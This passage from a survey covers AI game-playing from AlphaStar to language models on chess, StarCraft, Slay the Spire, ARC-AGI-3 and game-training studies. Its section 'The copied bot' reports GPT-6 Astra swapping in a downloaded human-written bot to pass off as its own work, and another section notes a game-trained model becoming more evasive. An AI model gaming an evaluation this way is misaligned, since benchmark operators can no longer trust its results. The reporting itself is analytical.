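The cost also made league training less attractive for practical work. In *AI and Wargaming*, a study for the UK Ministry of Defence, Goodman, Risi and Lucas (2020) judged that StarCraft and Dota 2 resemble military wargames more than chess, Go or Atari games do. But they estimated that the StarCraft results had cost several million dollars, including the development team, and looked for methods that would not need such an investment for every new game, such as letting programs choose among tactics that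 experts had already scripted.

DeepMind had hoped that AlphaStar's network design would help with weather prediction, climate modelling and language. The network used a transformer to process lists of units, and chose the parts of each action in sequence, much as a language model chooses words. Both ideas were already in use for language and influenced AlphaStar's design, so it is hard to credit AlphaStar with later progress in language models. The league was more original, but it suits problems in which opponents can look for each other's weaknesses, and most of the uses DeepMind listed have no opponents.

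### Why there was no immediate successor

DeepMind chose the game and set its own benchmark for success. It told Scientific American that it had met that benchmark and completed the StarCraft challenge. The challenge was still open by the standard of chess and Go, where programs had beaten the world's best players.

DeepMind's stated reason for leaving StarCraft, that it had completed the game, doesn't explain why it didn't choose another. Cost may have been a factor, and there was no obvious next game that was both much harder and as widely respected. By then the laboratory also had work that was useful in itself, such as AlphaFold. These explanations are guesses.

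Research on individual games continued. DeepMind returned to board games with Stratego in 2022, and StarCraft later became a test for language models that write bots. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) covers later programs for Honor of Kings, Rocket League and the racing game Gran Turismo. It also reports that by 2023 the game company Electronic Arts was using reinforcement learning to help test its new releases.

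## General-purpose language models play the old games

DeepMind moved on from StarCraft without naming a harder game, and the most general AI systems of the following years came from training on text and code rather than on games. A *large language model* is a transformer that has learned to predict what comes next in an enormous collection of writing. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and work through problems in steps. The same network can translate a letter, fix a computer program and play chess.

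AlphaZero had to start from random weights for each new game. A language model usually needs only the rules and the current position, and its weights stay the same from one game to the next. The trained program itself therefore transfers between games, which the earlier champions did not achieve. But language models learn from text that includes rule books, records of games and a great deal of advice on how to play, while AlphaZero learned without such text.

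Researchers then went back to the old games to test language models. IBM built Deep Blue to win at chess, but companies build language models for other work and use chess to see how well the models plan.

### Chess, poker and Werewolf in Game Arena

In August 2025, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine learning contests, opened Game Arena, where language models play each other in public. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* describes two problems with existing benchmarks. A model trained on the internet may have memorized the answers, and a test on which several models score nearly 100 per cent no longer distinguishes between them. Having people judge the answers avoids both problems but makes the scores subjective. A game needs no human judge, and it becomes a harder test as the opponents improve.

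Testing a language model on chess only partly rules out memorization. The internet contains a huge number of chess games, so a model may have memorized the standard openings. But most games soon reach a position that nobody has played before, and from then on the model has to find its own moves.

Game Arena began with a three-day knockout tournament between eight models from six companies, which OpenAI's o3 won. Hassabis, announcing the project, wrote that language models played "not very well atm!" *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025) rated models such as ChatGPT and Gemini at about amateur level, and noted that language models sometimes made illegal moves or resigned absurdly.

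A knockout is a poor way to rank players because one bad match can eliminate a strong player. For the official ranking, every model therefore plays every other model many times, and a formula similar to Elo turns the results into ratings. Google announced more than a hundred matches for each pair, but Chessdom quotes the organisers as saying 40 or more. The models received the position as text and could not use other software, which prevented them from running Stockfish and copying its moves.

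Such ratings compare the models only with each other. A model can top the list by beating weak opponents, and its rating does not show how it would do against a club player.

Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced two more games in February 2026. One was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which DeepStack and Libratus had played nine years earlier. The other was Werewolf, in which villagers try to work out through discussion which players are secretly werewolves. Models play both roles, so the game tests how well they deceive and how well they detect deception. Kelly suggests that this is a safe way to study manipulation, and that Werewolf tests the communication skills an office assistant needs. The second suggestion is plausible, but Kelly offers no evidence that models that do well at Werewolf make better assistants.

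At that time Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in both chess and Werewolf. In chess they were well ahead of the previous Gemini generation. The poker tournament was due to finish two days later. These standings predate the models tested on StarCraft in autumn 2026.

### How the models' chess differs from an engine's

Stockfish examines millions of positions a second. According to Kelly, language models instead use pattern recognition and "intuition" to narrow the search, much as people do. If so, they are closer than Deep Blue was to what Shannon and Simon wanted from a chess program.

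Kelly's evidence is the reasoning that the models write before they move, which mentions familiar ideas such as pawn structure and king safety. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that has learned from chess books will use their vocabulary whether or not those ideas determined its move.

The more human style is also much weaker. Google wrote in 2025 that Stockfish and AlphaZero would beat every leading language model "without a doubt". Gemini has improved since then, but Kelly does not suggest it has caught up with the engines.

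### Playing StarCraft directly

A chess position stays the same while a model thinks, but a StarCraft opponent keeps building. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* tested language models on *StarCraft: Brood War*, the 1998 expansion, using a version that people can play only through AI agents. Swerdlow had first tried this version with friends, who did surprisingly well although they had hardly played StarCraft before. They said they had told their agent to attack, and it had built a small army and handled everything else.

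Swerdlow ran 171 matches between the agents to see how far they could get alone. Each entry in the published rankings played 18 games, which is consistent with a single round robin among 19 combinations of model and setting. OpenAI's Astra, running in the company's coding program Codex, won all 18 games at its highest setting for reasoning effort. Anthropic's Claude Fable won 15.

None of the models played above beginner level. Swerdlow thought a human beginner who built gun towers beside the enemy base, a well-known early attack, would have beaten the winner in every game. The models often sent soldiers into a defended base one or two at a time. Codex tended to split the work among several copies of the model, with one running the economy, another producing the army and a third commanding it. The copies hardly communicated, so the commander sent each new soldier straight into battle while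 the others were still planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct Codex, it coordinated its attacks much better.

Thinking time was another difficulty. One of the strongest tactics was to send a single worker to harass the enemy base, because the opposing model often took dozens of seconds to respond and did nothing else in the meantime. In one game, xAI's Grok 4.6 issued only six batches of commands in 43 minutes and never built a soldier. Even the best systems acted far more slowly than AlphaStar, which took 277 actions a minute.

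| Model | Reasoning effort | Wins and losses | Actions per minute | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Extra high | 18–0 | 12.6 | $10.54 |
| Astra | Medium | 16–2 | 17.2 | $15.11 |
| Astra | Low | 14–4 | 25.7 | $21.07 |
| 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 11–7 | 8.0 | $3.23 |
| 5.6 Sol | Medium | 13–5 | 10.1 | $5.12 |
| 5.6 Sol | Low | 12–6 | 18.1 | $9.23 |

Swerdlow suggests that models that don't account for passing time may do better at lower effort settings. The results for 5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, fit this, but its settings differ by only one or two wins in 18 games, which could easily be luck. Astra did better with more effort, even though it acted half as often.

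### Writing a StarCraft bot in an hour

A language model can avoid the problem of speed by writing a program that plays for it. In StarSkirmish, a benchmark by Kai McPheeters, each model has one hour to write a Brood War bot in C++. The bot plays Protoss against other Protoss bots on three maps. The model starts with a bot that only gathers minerals, the code of three simple demonstration bots, and ready-made software for simulating fights and analysing maps. It can play practice games and read reports on them before changing its code, and its entry is whatever is in its folder when the hour ends.

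McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, published the first results on September 26. Ten models each wrote five bots, which played each other as well as nine competitive bots written by people and the three demonstration bots. Elo ratings calculated from all the games gave the chance that a bot with rating R would beat one with rating R<sub>i</sub>:

P = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(R<sub>i</sub> − R)/400</sup>)

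A bot rated 400 points below its opponent would therefore win one game in 11. McPheeters averaged each bot's chance of winning against the 12 bots written by people, then rescaled the average so that the weakest of those 12 scored 0 and the strongest, Stardust, scored 100. With made-up numbers, if the weakest bot averages 0.20, Stardust 0.95 and a model's bots 0.50, the model's score is 100 × (0.50 − 0.20) / (0.95 − 0.20) = 40. By this measure, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were practically tied for first place.

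Elo ratings depend on who else takes part, so scores can shift when new models join. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) switched to win rates against a fixed set of 13 bots, ten competitive and three for demonstration. In the results published on October 15, GPT-6 Astra was clearly first and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol second. Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 followed with scores between 37 and 39.

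GPT-6 Astra's five bots won only 7 per cent of their games against the three best human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. Each bot played each opponent 18 times, so together they won about 19 of 270 games. McPheeters adds that ordinary bot tournaments are considerably harder than these matches, which were played on three small maps.

The one-hour limit is severe. Stardust's author had far longer to work on it, and McPheeters wrote in September that the best models now gained significantly from more than an hour of reasoning. The 7 per cent therefore measures what a model can write in an hour, and the same model may do far better given a week.

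In the September version, every model ran at a high reasoning setting and used the same *harness*, the software that connects a model to a task and gives it tools. In the October version, each model ran at the highest setting available and used its own company's harness. Astra moved from a tie to a clear lead, but the scoring and the opponents also changed, so the results do not show which of these changes helped.

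The best predictor of a model's score was the number of practice games it played against the seven strongest bots during its hour. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon started playing them early, while still losing. This may be a good way to learn, or better programmers may be ready to test against strong opponents sooner. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 37 after practising almost entirely against weaker bots. Some luck was also involved, since Gemini 4 Argon's best and worst bots were 18 points apart.

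StarSkirmish is as much a programming test as a game. In both versions, its scores correlated with scores on a test of olympiad programming problems. But the October scores correlated only weakly with a widely used general index of AI ability, on which GPT-6 Astra only tied for fourth among the nine models. McPheeters suggests that companies may be tuning their models for the best-known tests. Because the comparison covers only nine models and uses a new test procedure, other explanations are just as likely.

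### The copied bot

On October 2, 2026, StarSkirmish ran a contest between GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. Kicevski (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* that Astra was doing badly when it downloaded Stardust, a bot Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen had written in 2020, and tried to use it in place of its own. McPheeters noticed, restored Astra's earlier code and let it continue.

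Reports differ on what happened next. *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that a few hours later McPheeters said the repaired bot could beat top entrants. Slashdot's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (2026) quotes a post from two days later, in which McPheeters asked whether Astra could avoid "going 0 — 1000" and answered that it could not. The two posts may refer to different opponents.

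Several headlines called the episode cheating, including Lane's (2026) *An OpenAI model was caught trying to cheat at StarCraft*. Kicevski writes that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one, but does not quote Astra's instructions, so it is unclear whether Astra broke an explicit rule or took a shortcut that the instructions did not forbid. StarSkirmish encourages some reuse by supplying demonstration bots and code libraries. The claim that Astra was "frustrated" goes beyond the evidence, which shows only that it was losing and fetched a stronger bot.

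An automatic score could not have shown the difference between Astra's work and Nielsen's. If McPheeters had not looked at the code, Astra's win rate would have gone up and the benchmark would have measured Nielsen's work. In version 0.2, the models had no internet access.

### Slay the Spire, and specialists on home computers

Slay the Spire is a single-player card game in which the player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and chooses new cards along the way. Losing one fight ends the run. The game's difficulty settings, called Ascension levels, range from 0 to 20. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) introduced SpireClimb, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI that uses this game and its sequel.

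The best language models won over 90 per cent of *Slay the Spire* runs at the easiest setting but at most 20 per cent at the hardest. Six months earlier, the best models had struggled to beat the game at all, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Much of the remaining trouble comes late in the hardest runs. Fujiwara (2026) reports in *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究* that the models die there from playing too safely.

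Programs built only for these games do much better. 8e9f, in *Amber Eye*, describes a program that a hobbyist trained on a desktop computer for about a month, using methods based on AlphaZero's. It started with almost no knowledge of the game and played about 13.8 million games. At the hardest setting it won 90 of 100 runs, examining up to 262,000 positions for each move without knowing which cards would be dealt next. *AlphaDefect* (2026) presents another specialised program, for the sequel. Its win rate is about 80 per cent, according to Kaneko (2026), who interviewed one of its developers in *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”は「石の加湿器」が大好きで、絶対に捨てゲーしない鬼メンタル*.

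| Hardest setting | Best language models | Specialist program | Top human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slay the Spire | 20% at most | Amber Eye, 90% | At least 80% |
| Slay the Spire 2 | 35% at most | AlphaDefect, about 80% | At least 80% |

The comparison is not exact, because Amber Eye plays only one of the game's characters and has a simulator for trying out moves, while the language models in SpireClimb operated the game much as a person would. But these differences are part of what makes Amber Eye a specialist. Its developers chose a single game, wrote a fast simulator for it and let the program practise millions of times.

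GPT-6 Astra is the reverse of Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could play no other game. It can write a working StarCraft bot, play StarCraft itself and attempt almost any other game that someone describes to it, but it loses at StarCraft to a bot that one person wrote in 2020. The hobbyist's card-game program shows how easy it has become to master a single game, and that AlphaZero's method works for a card game with a large element of chance.

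General models have won some difficult games. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, 2026, probably the first time a language model had done so. NetHack is a notoriously difficult dungeon game in which a character's death ends the game. Astra won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns, and could consult references, including the game's source code. Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake* reports that the bot repeatedly won Balatro, a card game based on poker, at the hardest difficulty, with help from numerical tools written in Python. Unlike StarCraft, both games allow unlimited time for each move.

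In January, Kenny built a harness for NetHack by hand, and several models struggled with it. Astra later wrote its own harness, and Kenny did not read the code. Kenny concluded that hand-crafting the harness had not been the way to win. That may be right, but Astra was also a much newer model, and nobody reported how it would have done with the January harness.

### Games that are new to the player

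Chess, StarCraft and NetHack all appear in the text that language models learn from. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, instead uses small turn-based games that its designers invented. The games, all of which people can solve, come without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

The first scores, in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, were 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* then reported 62.7 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another, on games that ARC Prize does not publish.

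The two harnesses differ in what they let the model retain. With the standard one, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the conversation when it became too long. The choice of harness affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Across six effort levels, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, and between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent with the other.

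Astra could evidently work out nearly all of these games, and it probably scored lower under the standard harness largely because some information never made it into its notes. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's model alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should cope with it. This is reasonable for comparing models, but the higher score is the better guide to what Astra can do in practice.

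ARC Prize also counts how many actions a player needs. It tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. With the better harness and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and 51.7 per cent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure because it thought AI systems would need more exploration to learn a game. The measure excludes the reasoning a model does between actions, and the participants, who were paid, were not chosen for their skill at puzzles. Still, Astra learned these games in fewer moves than a typical person, whereas DQN needed millions of frames to learn an Atari game.

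Astra's notes help explain how it played. It wrote down the rules of each game in its own compact shorthand, with the position of each object and the exact order of its planned moves. In a separate test where it could run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it began with a program that found routes, then added others for combat and for predicting where the patrols would go. The human participants had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats the results of that test as the joint work of the model and its software.

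Custom software had already produced very high scores. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, which reached 100 per cent in July 2026 by having a model build and test a working simulation of each game. Tycho played the public demonstration games, which developers can study while they design their software, so its score is weaker evidence than Astra's of an ability to handle new games.

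ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. The games have fixed goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Epoch AI tests learning differently, using the board game Earthborne Rangers. It looked for games too obscure for models to know from training, which AI systems play poorly at first but have room to improve at. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, so it can carry what it learns from one game to the next only through its notes or the conversation, whereas Amber Eye's 13.8 million games changed its network's weights.

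## Does training a language model on games make it better at other things?

GPT-6 Astra attempts games that it has not specially practised. Other researchers have instead trained a language model on games and then tested it on something else. This is the most direct way to measure how much general ability a game produces. AlphaZero's chess network could output only chess moves and evaluations, so nobody could test whether training on chess had made it better at mathematics.

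To interpret a higher score after training on games, researchers need to compare the trained model with the same model before training and with a copy trained on other data using the same amount of computing. The second comparison is needed because almost any extra training may teach a model to format its answers properly. Researchers also need to keep the test tasks out of training and out of decisions such as when to stop it. Most of the studies don't meet all of these requirements, usually because they compare game practice with imitation of recorded games instead of equal practice at another subject.

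### From some social games to others

In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a freely available Chinese model with about four billion weights, on Werewolves, Insider and Undercover, three games with secret roles. In Undercover, four players share a secret word and two others have a related one, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". Everyone describes their word, then votes on whom to eliminate. The team tested the model on Spyfall, Resistance and Chameleon, three games of the same type that they had left out of training.

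The model first imitated the turns of three stronger models in 292 games that they had won. It then learned by reinforcement learning, playing one seat alongside frozen copies of itself against Gemma-3-27B, a much larger Google model. The program played each starting position eight times and compared the results:

A<sub>i</sub> = (r<sub>i</sub> − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose a win earns 1, a loss earns −1, and the model wins six of the eight games. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the advantage A is 0.58 for each win and −1.73 for each loss. Training makes the text the model produced in the six wins more likely and the text from the two losses less likely. If the model wins all eight games, it learns nothing from that position.

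| Version of Qwen3-4B | Wins against Gemma, trained games | Wins against Gemma, held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| Untrained, with strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 steps of reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 steps | 85.6% | 44.7% |
| Second run, 180 steps | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| Average of ten runs with a lighter recipe | 75.0% | 45.8% |

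The improvement on the trained games is large and appeared in every run. The rise from 39 to 54 per cent on the held-out games is much less certain, because it comes from the best point in one run, which the team chose by looking at the held-out scores. The second run used the same recipe and finished no better than the untrained model. The ten lighter runs are a fairer guide because each stopped at a fixed step, and their gain was about seven points.

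Much of what the model learned was coordination. In Werewolves, the villagers united against a werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 after imitation alone. This coordination also worked against Qwen3.8-27B, which the model had not trained against. Across all six games, the model won 57 per cent of its games against Qwen when hunting for hidden players, up from 41 per cent. Its win rate on the hidden side stayed at 37.5 per cent against Qwen but had risen from 52 to 74 per cent against Gemma, so it had apparently learned to deceive Gemma in particular.

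He and colleagues also ranked their models on 17 social games. Scores rose in hidden-role games, and in bargaining for two of the three model sizes, but not significantly in bluffing games or several other kinds. Outside games, they used a test in which an assistant has a reason to hide unwelcome facts. Between the imitation stage and the end of training, outright falsehoods fell from 47 to 31 per cent of conversations, but the model became more evasive, with partial lies rising from 27 to 45 per cent, and it did not become significantly more truthful.

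Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from wins and losses alone. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) rewarded its model for identifying hidden roles and persuading others to vote its way, as well as for winning. The model won 72 to 96 per cent of its games, depending on the opponent.

### From tic-tac-toe and poker to mathematics

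Mathematics is further from the training games than Spyfall is from Werewolves. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, which has only three cards. Since one side may have an easier task, the program kept an average result b for each role in each game, and learned from the difference:

A = R − b

If the first player at tic-tac-toe averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win worth 1 has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model soon stopped writing out its reasoning and its scores fell.

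Liu and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks, six in mathematics and two covering a range of subjects. For comparison, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Untrained | Imitation | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
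| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, gained 8 to 10.5 points. The other two gained 2 points or less. The variety of games made little difference for Qwen3-4B-Base, which reached 43.4 after training only on Kuhn poker.

Another comparison by Liu and colleagues makes the gains from self-play look less impressive. On three new games, self-play raised the base model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash from 19 to 72 per cent, but the ordinary instruction-following model reached 66 per cent without any of this game training. In Pig Dice, the base model won 0.2 per cent of games and the instruction-following model won 97.6 per cent, so the base model was probably failing at something basic, such as giving a valid answer.

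Later tests of SPIRAL gave mixed results. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used the version of Qwen3-4B that already reasons before answering. SPIRAL raised the model's average on seven benchmarks from 60.7 to 63.8, and MARSHAL's own method, which added a cooperative card game, raised it to 62.8. Both methods lowered the model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. MARSHAL's method helped slightly more when several copies of the model worked together or debated, adding 3.0 to 3.5 points.

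Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. On the mathematics test AMC-23, the score fell from 50 to 45 per cent, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42 to 62. AMC-23 has only 40 questions, so the drop amounts to two answers. On Minerva Math, another mathematics test, the score rose from 24 to 42 per cent, close to the original result.

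Feng and colleagues argue that a model rewarded for winning also learns habits that are useless elsewhere, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. They therefore had GPT-4 rate how abstract the model's reasoning was, and gave less weight to games with a low rating. Their model scored 60 per cent on AMC-23. Because GPT-4's ratings helped teach the model how to reason, the score is weaker evidence of what a model learns from games alone.

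It is also unclear whether self-play is the best way to train. Liu and colleagues found that a model trained against a fixed opponent learned to beat it but improved less at reasoning, and Yuan and colleagues found that models trained this way did worse on other games. In experiments by He and colleagues, a fixed opponent worked better than self-play, which broke down after about 90 steps. Those games had four to six players instead of two, which may explain the difference.

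### Learning from a board-game expert

Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, used the methods of older game programs to train language models. They trained networks similar to MuZero on four small board games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, then turned the networks' searches into written explanations of the best move, the alternatives and the opponent's possible replies. The language model wrote its own answers, and a frozen copy that had been given the explanation guided it towards better ones.

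| Model | Average on six mathematics tests | Win rate on new games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 → 36.6 | 15% → 45% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off | 48.3 → 51.4 | 45% → 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning on | 74.9 → 75.0 | 54% → 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 → 19.2 | 45% → 50% |

Only the base model gained much in mathematics. A teacher that followed simple hand-written rules raised its score to 33.9, more than three quarters of the gain it made with the expert, so the expert's skill was not the main cause. Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on became better at new games but not at mathematics.

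### Snake and questions about pictures

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts images, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a ten-by-ten board, and the model had to name the best and worst next moves. In the second game, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees between two pictures.

After training on both Snake and the rotation game, the model's average score rose from 47.7 to 50.6 on visual mathematics and from 44.8 to 57.1 on geometry. The largest gain, from 54.9 to 81.7, was on counting and arithmetic questions about pictures of simple 3D objects. General vision scores barely changed. Snake helped more with coordinates, while the rotation game helped more with angles and lengths, which suggests that a game's content affects which skills improve.

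The untrained model averaged 49.1 across the three areas. Training it on Snake with the right moves marked as correct raised the average to 62.3, while marking random moves as correct gave 49.4. Training it to imitate the same Snake data lowered the average to 47.2. The Snake instructions included mathematical advice, such as calculating the distance to the nearest apple, but the average was still 59.5 without this advice.

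Training on mathematics instead of games also helped on some tasks. MM-Eureka, which other researchers trained on mathematics from the same starting model, scored 50.1 on visual mathematics and 79.3 on the questions about 3D objects. It did far worse on geometry, mostly because it scored only 3.8 on one test where the starting model scored 45.6. That low score may reflect trouble with the answer format more than with geometry.

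Xie and colleagues also tested their model on seven Atari games without further training. The total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of the extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man. The score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### Chess and the limits of practice

A model has to learn a game before training on it can improve other skills. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B on chess puzzles. Rewarding only the correct move failed for two of the three models. A reward from a separate chess network, which estimated the chance of winning after each move, worked better. Even so, all the models levelled off at 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles solved, compared with 66.5 per cent for chess models with an Elo rating of 1800. Training the models first on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 did not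 help.

Hwang and colleagues blame the models' lack of chess knowledge from their original training. They tested the models before reinforcement learning by giving them a position and up to five moves, and none ever worked out the resulting position correctly. Reinforcement learning can reward a good move only if the model sometimes finds one.

Better training before reinforcement learning can raise this limit. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight model on specially designed chess data, then used reinforcement learning. The resulting model played better than leading open reasoning models. Training it first to predict the best move gave the strongest play, but the reasoning it wrote did not always match the move it chose. Training it first on sequences of moves gave similar results with more consistent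 reasoning.

Good puzzle scores may not reflect general understanding. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports that KinGPT, a model with only 25 million weights that can do nothing except chess puzzles, beat recent chess-trained language models on beginner puzzles. There is still some evidence of benefits outside chess. *ChessArena* (2025) reports that adding chess to a model's reinforcement learning improved its results on other benchmarks.

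### What could explain the gains

Training carried over most consistently to similar games. It transferred from some hidden-role games to others and, in Yuan and colleagues' work, from Kuhn poker to a larger poker game. Simple board and card games also helped with mathematics, but mainly in base models. The most likely explanation for much of that gain is that practice helped the models use knowledge they already had. Base models have the most to gain from learning to work through a problem and give a usable answer. A simple rule-following teacher was also enough to produce most of the effect.

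Longer answers probably explain only part of the improvement. In Xie and colleagues' experiments, the changes that improved scores also made the model write more. But Yuan and colleagues penalised long answers and still saw gains, and in SPIRAL's training, answer length stayed roughly constant while reasoning scores rose.

Testing whether a model gains new abilities is harder. One way is to give the untrained model many attempts at each problem. If its chance of solving a problem on one attempt is p, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.6 on one problem but lowers it from 0.005 to 0 on another. The average success rate on a single attempt doubles, from about 15 to 30 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from nearly 100 to 50 per cent, because the trained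 model can no longer solve the second problem, which the untrained model would almost certainly have solved at least once.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, often saw this pattern after training models on mathematics, but there were exceptions. On the BoxNet task, which the untrained Qwen3-14B rarely solved, training raised its success from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent on one attempt and from 34 to 51 per cent when allowed 1,024 attempts. In a separate comparison, 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in 16 answers from the untrained one. Sixteen is a small sample, so the untrained model may also use those approaches occasionally. The game studies mostly report accuracy on single attempts, which cannot distinguish a new ability from one that the model now uses more often.

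The results also depend on the model family. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, and on many other subjects one improved while the other got worse. In the game studies, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2 points from SPIRAL and nothing in mathematics from Molfetta and colleagues' method. OctoThinker, which is not a Qwen model, gained 8 points, so the effect is not limited to Qwen. But the studies by Xie, He, Yuan and Feng and their colleagues used only Qwen models, and their gains may not appear in other families.

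## What the conquests have in common and where they differ

Before language models, researchers built a separate program for almost every game. The main programs differ in how much human knowledge they relied on and in where their methods were used next.

| Target and program | Year | Who chose it | What people supplied | What the trained program could do elsewhere | Where the method went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
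| Checkers (Samuel's program) | 1959 | Arthur Samuel, IBM | Rules, list of features, the value of pieces | Nothing | A related learning rule in TD-Gammon |
| Backgammon (TD-Gammon) | 1992 | Gerald Tesauro, IBM | Rules, board encoding; later, expert features and a short search | Nothing | Self-play with learned values, as in AlphaZero |
| Chess (Deep Blue) | 1997 | IBM | About 8,000 patterns, openings, endgames, special chips | Nothing | Little of it; PC programs reached champion level without the chips |
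| Atari (DQN) | 2015 | DeepMind, following a benchmark from Alberta | Score, list of actions, one network design | Nothing; one network per game | Agent57 and other Atari programs |
| Go (AlphaGo) | 2016 | DeepMind | Rules, 30 million positions from human games, tree search | Nothing | AlphaZero, MuZero, AlphaProof |
| Poker (DeepStack, Libratus) | 2017 | Teams at Alberta, Prague and Carnegie Mellon | Rules, bet sizes, a procedure for approaching equilibrium | Nothing | Pluribus, ReBeL, Student of Games |
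| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | 2019 | OpenAI | Shaped reward, scripts, a choice of 17 heroes out of 117 | Nothing outside Dota 2, though it could play alongside people | Training system shared with a robot-hand project |
| StarCraft II (AlphaStar) | 2019 | DeepMind and Blizzard | 971,000 human games, lists of units | Nothing | League training at Tencent |

### Patterns and exceptions

None of these trained programs could do anything outside its own game. Networks that could handle many tasks, such as Gato, learned them from the start by copying specialists. The methods were easier to reuse, though usually only in part. Risi and Preuss thought it possible but "utterly difficult" to move a complete solution for a game like StarCraft to a very different field, and expected researchers to recombine parts instead. AlphaProof, for example, combined AlphaZero's learning and search with a language model.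 In Sequoia Capital's *ReflectionAI founder Ioannis Antonoglou*, Antonoglou, who worked on AlphaGo and MuZero, says that engineers also used MuZero in YouTube video compression, in Tesla's self-driving system for a time, and in an AI pilot, but he doesn't say how much it improved any of them.

Later programs for the same game needed less human help, but moving to a harder game tended to require more again. AlphaGo learned from human games, AlphaGo Zero did not, and MuZero's search worked without the rules. According to Canaan and colleagues, once a program reaches a benchmark, researchers usually try to reach it again with less human expertise, less practice and slower reactions. But two years after AlphaGo Zero, AlphaStar depended heavily on recordings of people playing StarCraft, and OpenAI Five trained on a hand-made reward that DQN had not needed. Poker was an exception, since DeepStack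 beat professionals without learning from any human games.

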